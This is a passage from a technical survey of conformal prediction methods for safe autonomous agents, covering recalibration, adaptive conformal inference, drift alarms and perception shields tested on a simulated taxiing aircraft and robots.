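Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this loop for vehicles whose neighbours react to them. They prove that the loop converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how much the threshold changes when the data change, and the other is how much the data change when the threshold changes. If the product is 0.4, a difference of 0.10 between two thresholds shrinks to about 0.001 after five rounds. If the product is above 1, the loop may never converge. In their simulations, recalibration raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal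 methods. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the theory establishes convergence, not coverage after each round.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin that protects each round. Their example is a car passing a pedestrian who reacts to it. Let q be the calibrated error bound under the old plan, Δ the largest change in the car's control inputs, and β a limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path responds to such changes. The error bound for the new plan is

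q + βΔ

If q is 1 metre, β is 2 and Δ is 0.1, the car must allow 1.2 metres. The first plan must already be safe, for instance because it uses a very large margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for feedback controllers.

The confidence formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use also needs more data than the Beta distribution. They replace α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). When α = δ = 0.05, this is positive only if n is at least 600, while the Beta distribution requires an n of at least 59.

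These methods assume that small changes have limited effects, which makes them difficult to apply to rules. A slightly higher threshold can add "right" to a prediction set and switch the action from going straight to turning left, so the sensitivities may not be small, or even finite.

Engineers can still recalibrate a few times, freeze the thresholds and rules, and then test the frozen agent on new runs. If 299 independent runs contain no miss, they support the same 1% limit as the earlier assurance claim, whether or not the thresholds had converged before the freeze. Recalibrating on those test runs would produce a different agent, which would need another test.

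### Calibrating against the worst state

Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid closed-loop shift by making the score independent of the robot's path. Their four-legged robot crosses a room full of chairs, using a neural network that draws a box around each obstacle. The procedure is:

1. Collect a set of rooms that resemble those where the robot will operate.
2. In each room, run the network from every position in a fixed list that the path planner can use.
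3. Find the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow to contain all the visible obstacles from every position. This is the room's score.
4. Apply conformal prediction to the room scores, and enlarge the boxes in new rooms by the resulting threshold.

If a new room's score is below the threshold, the enlarged boxes are correct from every listed position, so it doesn't matter which ones the robot visits. The same reasoning applies to a planner that depends on the calibration draw. The planner must also treat hidden areas as unknown and avoid any movement that would make a collision inevitable.

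Mei and colleagues used 400 simulated rooms, with 400 positions in each, and had to enlarge the boxes by 0.75 metres for a permitted error rate of 15%. A comparison method that averaged errors over positions enlarged them by only 0.05 metres, but it missed obstacles more often than permitted at every level tested. With the worst-position method, the robot had no collisions in 100 new rooms.

In later tests with 30 arrangements of chairs, a real robot using the worst-position method avoided collisions in 90% of them, while the robot using the averaged method collided in half. At a higher speed, the worst-position method had collisions in three of 15 trials. That rate of 20% is above the permitted 15%, but three collisions in so few trials are not enough to show that the guarantee failed.

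The method makes the robot treat some free space as occupied. In a gap of about 1.8 metres between chairs, the robot considered only 0.4 metres free. It recovered some space by combining views, since an area that one correct view shows to be free must be free. In simulated rooms with rotated chairs, using a different network that mapped occupied space more precisely raised by about 40 percentage points the share of runs that reached the goal. The method assumes that obstacles don't move.

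For the aircraft, a "room" could be one stretch of taxiway in one set of lighting conditions. Engineers could place a simulated aircraft in all 15 states at 20 points along it and record the highest score that any true state receives. For α = 0.01, they would need at least 99 stretches, or 29,700 images, which is far fewer than 851,000. The guarantee would then cover every image from those positions throughout a run, even if the same shadow spoiled many of them. However, the 99 stretches must be representative of new ones, and the hardest position in each determines its score, so the sets could be large even for bright, easy images.

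### New weather without new labels

Methods based only on the mix of states cannot correct for rain. The best remedy is to collect labelled images in the rain, but sometimes only unlabelled ones are available. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study calibration with pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions treated as true labels.

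Plain pseudo-labels work badly. The network's top label always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low. With the score they use, each set contains at most one label unless there are ties, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − L − Kρ

where L is the network's average loss on the original labelled data, K is how sensitive its outputs are to changes in the image, and ρ limits how far the images have changed. If L = 0.10 and Kρ = 0.08, the guarantee at α = 0.05 is only 77%.

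The improved method keeps the network's label when the network is confident and substitutes a random label when it isn't. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. Labelled images from the original conditions determine how confident the network must be. The table shows measured coverage for a target of 80%, on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST) with increasing added noise.

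| Data and noise level | Original calibration | Plain pseudo-labels | Some random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 75.9% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The random labels helped considerably but didn't always restore the target. They also made some sets larger than necessary. At the middle noise level on CIFAR-10, the sets averaged 3.84 labels, compared with 2.34 for sets calibrated with true labels.

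The theory assumes that each label is as common as before, so it applies to an aircraft that visits the same mix of states in the rain. If the rain also changes how the aircraft steers, and so changes that mix, the bound weakens by a further term for the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. For a shield, pseudo-labels are at best a temporary measure until engineers can collect labelled images. Updating the thresholds online is another option if the agent learns the true state soon after acting.

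### A checklist for collecting calibration data

1. List the states and the conditions that affect how they look, such as lighting, rain and speed. Place the aircraft in every state under each condition, because ordinary taxi runs may rarely visit the dangerous ones.
2. Within each state, vary the exact position, the heading and the point along the taxiway. Include positions that the aircraft reaches after a mistake.
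3. Use the camera, image processing and retry rules of the finished system.
4. Keep all images from one run, and preferably one taxiway, in the same part of the data. When Lawal and colleagues split readings from the same jet engine between training and calibration, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.
5. Fix the network and the score before calibrating. Collect enough images for a bound that holds in all states at once, or calibrate against the worst state.
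6. Freeze the thresholds and rules, then run the complete agent where another instrument can record its true state.
7. Compare the miss rate in each state with the calibration results. If only the mix of states has changed, separate thresholds already allow for it. If the miss rate within a state has clearly risen, look for a change in the images or for errors that persist from one frame to the next, and collect new labelled data under those conditions.

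## Adjusting prediction sets while the agent runs

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) changes the miscoverage level each time the agent learns whether a prediction set contained the true state. Unlike fixed thresholds, it can therefore respond to rain that starts in the middle of a taxi run. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed ACI in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data that change over time in unknown ways, such as stock prices.

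### The update rule

Let α be the target miss rate and α(t) the level the agent uses at step t. After each step, err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true state and 0 if it didn't. The next level is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The step size γ controls how fast the level changes. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each hit raises the level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0095, so one miss cancels 19 hits. The table shows five updates for an agent with 99 calibration scores.

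| Step | α(t) | Score used as threshold | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 95th smallest | hit | 0.0505 |
| 2 | 0.0505 | 95th smallest | miss | 0.0410 |
| 3 | 0.0410 | 96th smallest | miss | 0.0315 |
| 4 | 0.0315 | 97th smallest | hit | 0.0320 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 97th smallest | hit | 0.0325 |

If the level falls below 0.01, the agent would need a 100th score, which it doesn't have, so the set contains all 15 states. If the level rises to 1, the set is empty.

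A larger γ makes the level adjust faster but the sets less stable. With γ = 0.1, a single miss at step 1 would lower the level to −0.045, and the next 11 sets would contain every state. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices with 90% coverage. They show results for four stocks, which they chose from 12 because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level's coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

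### Why the average miss rate approaches the target

The proof doesn't require exchangeability, or any other assumption about the data:

1. The level changes by less than γ at each step. Below 0, the set contains every state and can't miss, so the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses), because all the intermediate levels cancel.
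3. Rearranging gives: average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).
4. By line 1, the difference between the first and last levels is at most max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + γ. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With α(1) = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.0096 after 10,000.

For safety, only an excess of misses matters, and the limit on that is much tighter. The level can fall by at most α(1)+γ, so the number of misses in the first T steps is at most

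αT + (α(1)+γ)/γ

In the example, this is 0.05T + 6, or 56 misses in 1,000 steps and 506 in 10,000.

### What a long-run average leaves out

A method can meet this guarantee without using the camera. If it reports the full set of 15 states 19 times, then an empty set once, and repeats this cycle forever, its miss rate is exactly 5%.

ACI can behave almost as badly. Suppose the camera breaks and any set with fewer than all 15 states misses the true state. Once the misses push α(t) below 0.01, the agent reports all 15 states. Each of these full sets counts as a hit, so after 19 of them α(t) is back at 0.01. The agent then reports a smaller set, misses, and the cycle repeats. At ten images per second, the aircraft would act on a set that excludes the true state every two seconds, while its long-run coverage stayed at 95%.

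After 900 hits in a row on easy images, α(t) would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. If the aircraft then entered a difficult stretch, the prediction sets could miss the true state 52 times in a row before they grew to include every state.

The designer can prevent this by never letting α(t) rise above α. The average miss rate may then stay below 5%, which does no harm, but the sets never become smaller than those from ordinary calibration at level α. In return, the limit of 0.05w + 6 misses applies to every stretch of w steps, not just the first w, and at most five misses can occur in a row.

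### What a verified rule can still claim

If the rules provably permit only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set, the agent can take an unacceptable action only when the set doesn't contain the true state. With ACI, it can take at most 506 such actions in its first 10,000 decisions. This bound holds for any sequence of images, even when the agent's own steering affects which images it sees.

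The claim concerns how often decisions rest on false sets over a long period. It gives no probability for the present decision and is nearly useless for a short run. In the first 100 decisions, it allows 11 false sets, whereas the earlier assurance claim limited the chance of any false set to 1%. ACI therefore can't replace run-level calibration in the assurance claim. Conformal Decision Theory, which applies a similar update to the agent's decisions, has the same limitation.

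As with marginal coverage, all 506 false sets could also fall on decisions where one particular rule fires.

Using a separate level for each of the 15 states reduces this problem for guards that depend on excluding a dangerous state. Once the agent learns the true state, it updates only that state's level, so the earlier proof applies to each state separately. In n visits to the far right, the sets omit the true state at most 0.05n + 6 times. For a state that the aircraft visits only 20 times, however, this bound still allows seven omissions.

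### Late, lost and missing labels

ACI requires feedback after each step on whether the prediction set missed the true value. For a forecast, tomorrow's share price shows whether today's interval was right. A camera image doesn't come with the aircraft's true position, so the agent could get it from precise satellite positioning or sensors in the taxiway, or people could label the images later. If such an instrument always worked, the aircraft would do better to steer by it, so realistically the instrument is slow or works only in some places.

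#### Delay

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) covers the case where results arrive τ steps late. Each update applies to the level used τ steps earlier, so the procedure splits into τ interleaved ACI sequences. Each sequence has its own starting error, which makes the bound τ times as large. For τ = 20, the bound after 10,000 steps rises from 0.0096 to 0.192.

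Keeping a single threshold works better. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a method that applies each result to the current threshold as soon as it arrives. For scores between 0 and B, a step size η and a longest delay of d steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

B/(ηT) + (d+1)/T

With B = 1, η = 0.01 and an equivalent delay, this is 0.012 after 10,000 steps.

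Neither bound ensures that corrections arrive in time to help. If a shadow covers 10 frames and the labels arrive 20 frames later, the sets grow only once the aircraft is back in sunlight. El Halabi and Brandt simulated delayed labels with prediction errors that were correlated over time. When the delay was much shorter than the time over which the correlation faded, large step sizes gave the best intervals. Once the delay reached about that length, the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest they tried. With independent errors, delay made no difference, and raising the step size γ from 0.001 to 0.128 made the intervals only about 7% worse on a score that combines width and misses.

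#### Lost labels

An agent may also be unable to track every image that is waiting for a label. In Wang and Simeone's method, it tracks at most K images at once, chosen at random. If the agent had a 20% chance of receiving a particular label, that label counts five times as much in the update, which compensates on average for the labels it didn't receive. Full and empty sets don't need tracking, because the agent already knows whether they contain the true label.

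Tracking only some of the images awaiting labels does little harm if the agent has enough capacity. If labels can take up to 100 steps to arrive, tracking every image means following 101 at once. Wang and Simeone show that, over T steps with a maximum delay of d, a capacity on the order of ln(T/d) is enough for the error to shrink at the same rate as when every image is tracked. For T = 10,000 and d = 100, that logarithm is only 4.6. But the method depends on knowing the chance of receiving each label. If satellite positioning fails mainly beside tall buildings, where shadows also spoil the images, too many of the labels that arrive will be for easy images, and the agent won't know how to weight them.

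#### No labels for the agent's own predictions

Sometimes the agent never learns whether the sets it acted on were right. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must choose at each step between reporting a set and asking for the image's true label. It asks at random, and from each answer, it can tell how every possible threshold would have performed on that image. Over T steps, it asks about T^(−1/3) of the time, or 4.6% for 10,000 steps. Even if each question counts as a miss, its expected coverage is at least a chosen level minus an error that shrinks at the same rate.

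For the aircraft, asking a question could mean stopping while an operator measures its position. However, Skalse and colleagues assume that the sequence of images is fixed in advance. The aircraft's prediction sets affect where it steers and therefore what it sees next, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover this case.

If the agent has no way to get labels, it can't update its prediction sets and must rely on its original calibration, with all the assumptions that requires.

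### Later methods and what they repair

With a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving even when the data have stopped changing. Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors showed in 2024 that shrinking the steps over time can solve this. Long-run coverage still holds for any data, and if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold settles at the right value under mild conditions. But the agent reacts slowly to a change late in its run. For example, a step size of t^(−0.6) has fallen to 0.004 by step 10,000.

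ACI also reacts only after a miss. Conformal PID control adds two terms to the basic update. One corrects for the total error so far. The other forecasts future scores, so the sets can grow before a predictable difficulty such as nightfall.

Other methods, called strongly adaptive, address the weakness of a single average by adapting over every time window. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the guarantee for these methods concerns a loss function that measures how well the threshold tracks the scores. This doesn't directly guarantee coverage in each window.

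#### The cost of enforcing the average

Gui and colleagues study how much guaranteeing long-run coverage worsens a method's performance when the data are well behaved enough for ordinary conformal prediction to work. They require the average miss rate over T steps to stay within κT^(−β) of α for any data, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. They then count the steps on which either the method's set or an ideal predictor's set contains the truth, but not both. The ideal predictor has exactly the right miss probability at every step.

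The smallest achievable count grows like √T for β up to 1/2, no faster than without the requirement, and like T^β above 1/2. This is because even the ideal predictor's misses fluctuate by chance. At a 5% miss rate, the number of misses in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 22. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a deviation of 315 misses, so it rarely matters. With β = 0.7, it allows only eight, so the method must often override a good set. ACI with a constant step size meets the strictest requirement, β = 1, so it disagrees with the ideal predictor on a roughly constant share of steps, however long it runs.

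Gui and colleagues achieve the lowest possible growth rate with a simple change to split conformal prediction. The agent uses the ordinary set by default. If a miss would break the upper limit, it reports every label, and if a hit would break the lower limit, it reports an empty set to force a miss. Forced misses are undesirable in a safe agent. However, when the two limits differ, the looser one determines the growth rate, so a strict limit on excess misses alone need not raise it.

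*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies an even stricter upper limit, under which the number of misses by each step t may never exceed αt. At α = 0.05, the first 19 sets must therefore contain every state. Even if the agent knows the distribution perfectly, the total extra set size over T steps must grow at least like log T when T is known in advance, and at least like T^(1/3) if the expected extra size must stay low at every step. This limit suits an agent with a limited budget for correcting mistakes. It still allows clusters of misses, because an agent with none in its first 9,000 steps could then miss 450 times in a row.

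### Two safety filters that use ACI

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines ACI with a filter that switches a robot from its task to a learned safe policy. A neural network estimates how safe the task's next action is. After each step, the filter compares this estimate with an updated one based on the new camera image, and ACI sets a margin for overestimates. If overestimates repeatedly exceed the margin, it becomes infinite and the filter has to switch to the safe policy.

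The experiment used a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method. The table shows averages per run. An unsafe step is one that the learned network rated unsafe, not necessarily a collision.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
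| ACI, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACI, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACI made the car much safer by this measure with only slightly more use of the safe policy, although the car reached few goals with either filter. The guarantee covers only the network's safety estimates and doesn't certify the safe policy.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that the second limitation can be serious. In its simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Huriot and colleagues' filter was comparing the network with itself, and the network was consistently wrong, so the error it measures stayed at zero for several steps and the car hit an obstacle.

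Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the state a learned model predicted and the state an encoder infers from the next image. ACI turns these distances into a radius, and the filter uses the worst safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply and the car steered away in time.

They also tested a robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded motions in 480 runs. When the model received images ten frames late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the three other filters. Their filter was slower, taking about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but it was still fast enough for the arm's 15 steps per second.

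The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, there is a 75% probability that at most 45% of the distances exceed the radius in a very long run, and this limit is higher for a short run. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter only reacts to errors and has no formal safety guarantee. The inferred state also isn't a true label, so an encoder that misreads a shadow the same way every time may cause no alarm.

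### Betting against exchangeability

A broken camera calls for the agent to stop relying on its prediction sets, not to keep adjusting them. A conformal test martingale can provide the alarm. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in the early 2000s. It treats the test as a series of bets against exchangeability, starting with a capital of 1:

1. When a labelled image arrives, compute its p-value, the fraction of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
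2. Multiply the capital by f(p), where f is a betting function that is never negative and averages 1 over p-values from 0 to 1.
3. Add the new score to the list, and raise the alarm if the capital reaches 1/δ.

If the images are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences. With δ = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

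The betting function f(p) = 0.5/√p increases the capital when scores are unusually high. Suppose rain begins and the next five p-values are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04. The multipliers are 2.5, 5, 1.67, 2.5 and 2.5, so the capital rises from 1 to 130 and passes the alarm level of 100 at the fifth image.

The capital shrinks while nothing is wrong. With this function, it typically falls below a millionth of its starting value within 100 ordinary images, so a later change would take much longer to detect. One remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms are then on average at least 1/δ images apart, but the limit on them no longer covers the whole lifetime, so the designer needs a much smaller δ.

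An ordinary shadow can also trigger a false alarm by producing high scores in several consecutive video frames, because frames within a run are never truly exchangeable. Engineers can solve this with run-level calibration. They keep a fixed reference list of scores, use the highest capital in each calibration run as that run's score, and set the alarm level at the threshold calculated from these run scores.

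The p-values also require true labels. An agent without labels can bet on a score that depends only on the image, such as one minus the network's highest output. This can detect fog, but not a change that leaves the network confidently wrong. With or without labels, the agent should bet on the raw scores rather than on whether ACI's adjusted sets miss the true label, since ACI's corrections could hide the change.

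### Switching to a verified fallback

The alarm can enter the belief store like any other percept, as "the calibration is no longer valid". The designer then adds a rule that replaces every prediction set with all 15 states and starts the fallback. A model checker can verify the property

□ (B calibration invalid → fallback active)

As with any fallback, the designer must also show that it is acceptable in all 15 states.

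The switch doesn't protect the aircraft before the alarm. If detection takes five labelled images and labels arrive 20 frames late, the aircraft acts on unreliable sets for about 25 frames. At ten frames per second and a speed of 5 metres per second, it travels 12.5 metres in that time, which may be enough to leave the taxiway. A lower alarm level shortens the delay but causes more unnecessary stops.

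The belief should also stay in the store until engineers have found the cause and, if necessary, recalibrated. If the agent could delete it after a few images without an alarm, an aircraft with a broken camera could repeatedly resume taxiing and raise the alarm.

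## Testing the assembled agent

Every part of an agent can pass its own tests while the whole agent performs badly. Prediction sets that meet their coverage target may be so large that no action is acceptable in every member, and the rare set that omits the true state may occur where the error does the most damage. Scarbro and colleagues tested the whole agent on the taxiing aircraft. Their shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

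### The conformal shield

The method starts with permissions for an aircraft that always knows its state. These permissions allow an action if its lowest possible risk of failure within five steps is at most λ. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. That always leaves at least one allowed action, even when the safest one is very dangerous. A fixed limit excludes such actions, but may leave some states with no allowed action. Applying these permissions to prediction sets requires no model of the camera.

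Scarbro and colleagues used 825 images for calibration and another 825 for testing, out of 5,500 from the simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft. They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for λ. For each combination, they modelled an agent that chose the worst permitted action, one that chose at random and one that chose the safest. They then used PRISM to calculate the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing a run of up to 30 steps that began on the centreline. The baseline used the network's single best guess and the ordinary shield.

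Higher coverage reduced the probability of failure but made the aircraft get stuck more often, because larger sets leave fewer actions that suit every member. A stricter λ had the same two effects. At 99% and 99.5% coverage, the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the baseline, which could never get stuck. At 95% coverage, the aircraft got stuck much less often, and the conformal shield completed more runs than the baseline.

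The result at 95% is the most encouraging. At the higher levels, some of the reduction in failures comes from runs ending early, because a stuck state ends the run in the model and an aircraft that has stopped can't fail later.

These probabilities are only estimates, because the model leaves out any set that never appeared in the test images. With about 55 test images per state, a set that occurs 1% of the time in a given state has a 58% chance of being left out.

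The limit λ = 0.1 is also about as strict as this model of the aircraft allows. When the aircraft is at the far right and pointing right, the best action is to turn left, but that command becomes "go straight" or "turn right" 5% of the time each, and either one ends in failure. The lowest possible risk is therefore 10%, so a limit below 0.1 would leave no permitted action in this state. Over two steps, the lowest possible risk is 14.5%, which exceeds even λ = 0.1. Scarbro and colleagues report that their baseline always had a permitted action, so it either used a looser limit or looked less far ahead than "five steps" suggests. Their PRISM program takes five internal steps for each movement of the aircraft, so the lookahead may be only one movement.

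### What the theorem covers

The limit of 1−(1−λ)ⁿ on the probability of failure within n steps applies only to perfect perception. The proof is by induction:

1. The aircraft starts in a state with at least one permitted action.
2. Any permitted action avoids failure at the next step with probability at least 1−λ.
3. By assumption, the aircraft never reaches a stuck state, so if it hasn't failed, it again has a permitted action.
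4. Repeating this n times gives a probability of at least (1−λ)ⁿ that the aircraft hasn't failed.

For 30 steps, the limit is about 0.96 with λ = 0.1 and above 0.99 with the two looser settings.

Looking further ahead doesn't improve the limit in general. Scarbro and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that never fails and one that fails with probability λ. The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, so it permits the risky action every time. An agent that always takes the risky action reaches the limit exactly. In another example, a permitted action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the assumption in line 3 can fail badly.

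Scarbro and colleagues left guarantees for the conformal shield itself, both for a single decision and for a whole run, to future work. Heck and colleagues have since built shields that guarantee total risk stays within a chosen limit, but their method assumes full knowledge of the decision process and doesn't address perception errors.

### A comparison with shields that use memory

The conformal shield uses only the latest image. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal compare it with shields that track the probability of each state over time. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't observe the state directly. Researchers call the tracked probabilities a belief, which differs from the stored statements that a rule's guard tests.

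After each action and image, the update works as follows:

1. Use the model of the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability of each new state.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the network would give its current output in that state.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The single-belief shield performs this update using the network's measured error rates. It permits an action if the states where the action is acceptable have a combined probability of at least β.

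The interval envelope allows for the fact that a limited number of images can't determine the error rates exactly. It uses a range for each rate and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. Suppose there are two states, and the first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network's current output has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. If the state doesn't change, the lowest possible updated probability of the first state is

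(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is acceptable only in the first state passes if β is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

Every shield used outputs from the same network, which came from the earlier study. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed an action at each step, and if the shield blocked it, the agent took a random permitted action. Runs lasted 20 steps. Under "uniform" perception, the simulator drew the network's error rates for each run at random from the ranges. Under "adversarial" perception, it used a fixed set of rates, found by searching for those that caused the most failures. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

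| Shield | Uniform: fail | Uniform: stuck | Uniform: safe | Adversarial: fail | Adversarial: stuck | Adversarial: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5 | 85.5 | 2 | 15.5 | 84 | 0.5 |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75 | 0 | 25 | 74.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Interval envelope, β = 0.9 | 32 | 46 | 22 | 39 | 41 | 20 |
| Single belief (β = 0.95 uniform, 0.9 adversarial) | 47 | 15 | 38 | 56 | 3 | 41 |

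None of these agents is fit to steer an aircraft. The conformal shield had the fewest failures, but only because it stopped most runs. The single-belief shield completed the most runs.

The adversarial comparison is not entirely equal because Scarbro and Mangal searched for error rates that were bad for the interval envelope, then reused them for the other shields. Rates chosen against the conformal shield might have harmed it more.

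#### How many runs each row contains

Scarbro and Mangal state that each row contains 200 runs, but their confidence intervals for the envelope and single-belief shields match 100 runs. For a 47% failure rate, they give an interval of 37% to 57%, whereas 200 runs would give 40% to 54%, the interval they report for 47% elsewhere in the paper. All the percentages in those rows are also whole numbers, as they would be with 100 runs. The intervals in the conformal rows match 200 runs, and those rows include a rate of 12.5%, which is impossible with 100.

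The main differences remain with the smaller number. The gap between 12.5% and 32% failures is far too large to be due to chance, and the single-belief shield's lead in safe runs, 38% to 25%, is probably real. The difference between 25% for the conformal shield and 22% for the envelope could easily be due to chance.

#### What a stuck run costs

The ranking depends on what happens after the aircraft gets stuck. Suppose the fallback fails in a share f of stuck runs, whichever shield is in use. Under uniform perception, the total failure rates are 12.5% + 85.5%f for the conformal shield at 99.5% coverage and 47% + 15%f for the single-belief shield. These are equal when f is about 0.49, so the conformal shield is safer if the fallback fails in less than about half of stuck runs. The same calculation for the envelope gives almost the same value of f. If the aircraft can stop safely and wait for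 a tow, the conformal shield is the safest of the three, although it would need a tow on most journeys.

### Why the conformal shield failed or got stuck so often

The chance of at least one miss, meaning a prediction set that omits the true state, grows with the length of a run. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 64% with 95% coverage and 9.5% with 99.5% coverage. In this comparison, an action that is acceptable in the true state always keeps the aircraft in the safe region, so if the conformal shield used the same permissions, a failure could begin only with a miss.

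The observed failure rates of 75% and 12.5% are higher, perhaps because the shield uses separate sets for position and heading, whose miss rates can add up. The chance of at least one miss in 20 steps can reach 88% if each set misses 5% of the time, and 18% if each misses 0.5% of the time. Both observed rates lie between the values for one set and two. Separate sets also allow extra combinations of position and heading, which can make the shield remove more actions.

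The simulated perception may also have been worse than the real network. If an error never occurred in 55 images of a state, the 95% interval for its rate still extends to 6.5%, and the simulator can sample any rate in that interval. The intended coverage is not guaranteed at the sampled rates.

The lack of memory probably explains much of why the conformal shield gets stuck. An uncertain image produces a large set even if the previous ten images left little doubt about the aircraft's position. Scarbro and Mangal also tested a shield that calculated probabilities from the latest image alone, using error data from the original taxiing network. At its most cautious setting, it failed in 8.5% of runs and got stuck in the other 91.5%. At a looser setting, it failed in 64% and never got stuck. Although this shield wasn't conformal, its results followed a pattern very similar to the conformal shield's.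 On the same data, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs, got stuck in 1% and completed 63%.

A shield that tracked which states were still possible over time, but not their probabilities, still got stuck in 91% of those runs because it treated very unlikely states the same as likely ones. A conformal agent could carry its prediction sets forward and rule out unlikely states, but the comparison didn't include one.

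Unlike the conformal shield, the envelope also has a guarantee for whole runs with imperfect perception. For this aircraft, the probability of staying in the safe region for H steps is at least β^H, with a chosen confidence over the data used to measure the network's errors. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this bound is only 36%. In the main taxiing experiment, 66% of runs under uniform perception had no failure. The envelope took 83 milliseconds per step, which would use most of the time between images at ten frames per second. The single-belief shield took about 9 microseconds per step.

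### How far one simulated task can go

These studies show that prediction sets can reduce failures, that most of the reduction can come from stopping, and that the best setting depends on the fallback. They can't provide a failure rate for a real aircraft. Both used the same 15 states, and neither ran the complete agent on a stream of camera images. They took the network's outputs from tables of how often it had made each error.

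This probably favours the shields with memory. In the simulations, each output is fresh evidence about the aircraft's position, but a real shadow can cause the same error in ten consecutive frames. A shield that treats those frames as ten independent readings will become confident in the wrong state. The shadow would affect the conformal shield too, but that shield wouldn't become more confident with each frame.

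The advantage of memory also varied between tasks. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, perception almost identified the state, and every shield that could run completed 97% to 99% of runs at its best setting. In a task with a limited fuel supply, the shield without memory completed 97% of runs under uniform perception, compared with 62% for the single-belief shield. Scarbro and Mangal tested the conformal shield only on the taxiing task, so its performance on the others is unknown.

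### Conformal maps of hazardous ground

In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) test a system called COPPOL on a different task, planning a rover's path across a satellite image. A neural network gives each pixel a probability of being hazardous, and conformal calibration sets the probability at which COPPOL marks the pixel as a hazard. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then looks for a path to its goal and loses points for entering a marked area.

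The guarantee limits the average share of hazardous pixels that the map misses in an image. This is weaker than a guarantee that the map rarely misses a hazard. At α = 0.05, the map could miss no hazardous pixels in 19 images, miss all of them in the twentieth, and still meet the guarantee.

The table compares an ordinary threshold with two versions of COPPOL. One version also runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, to better measure the network's uncertainty. "Found" is the share of hazardous pixels that the map marked, and "correct" is the share of marked pixels that were hazardous.

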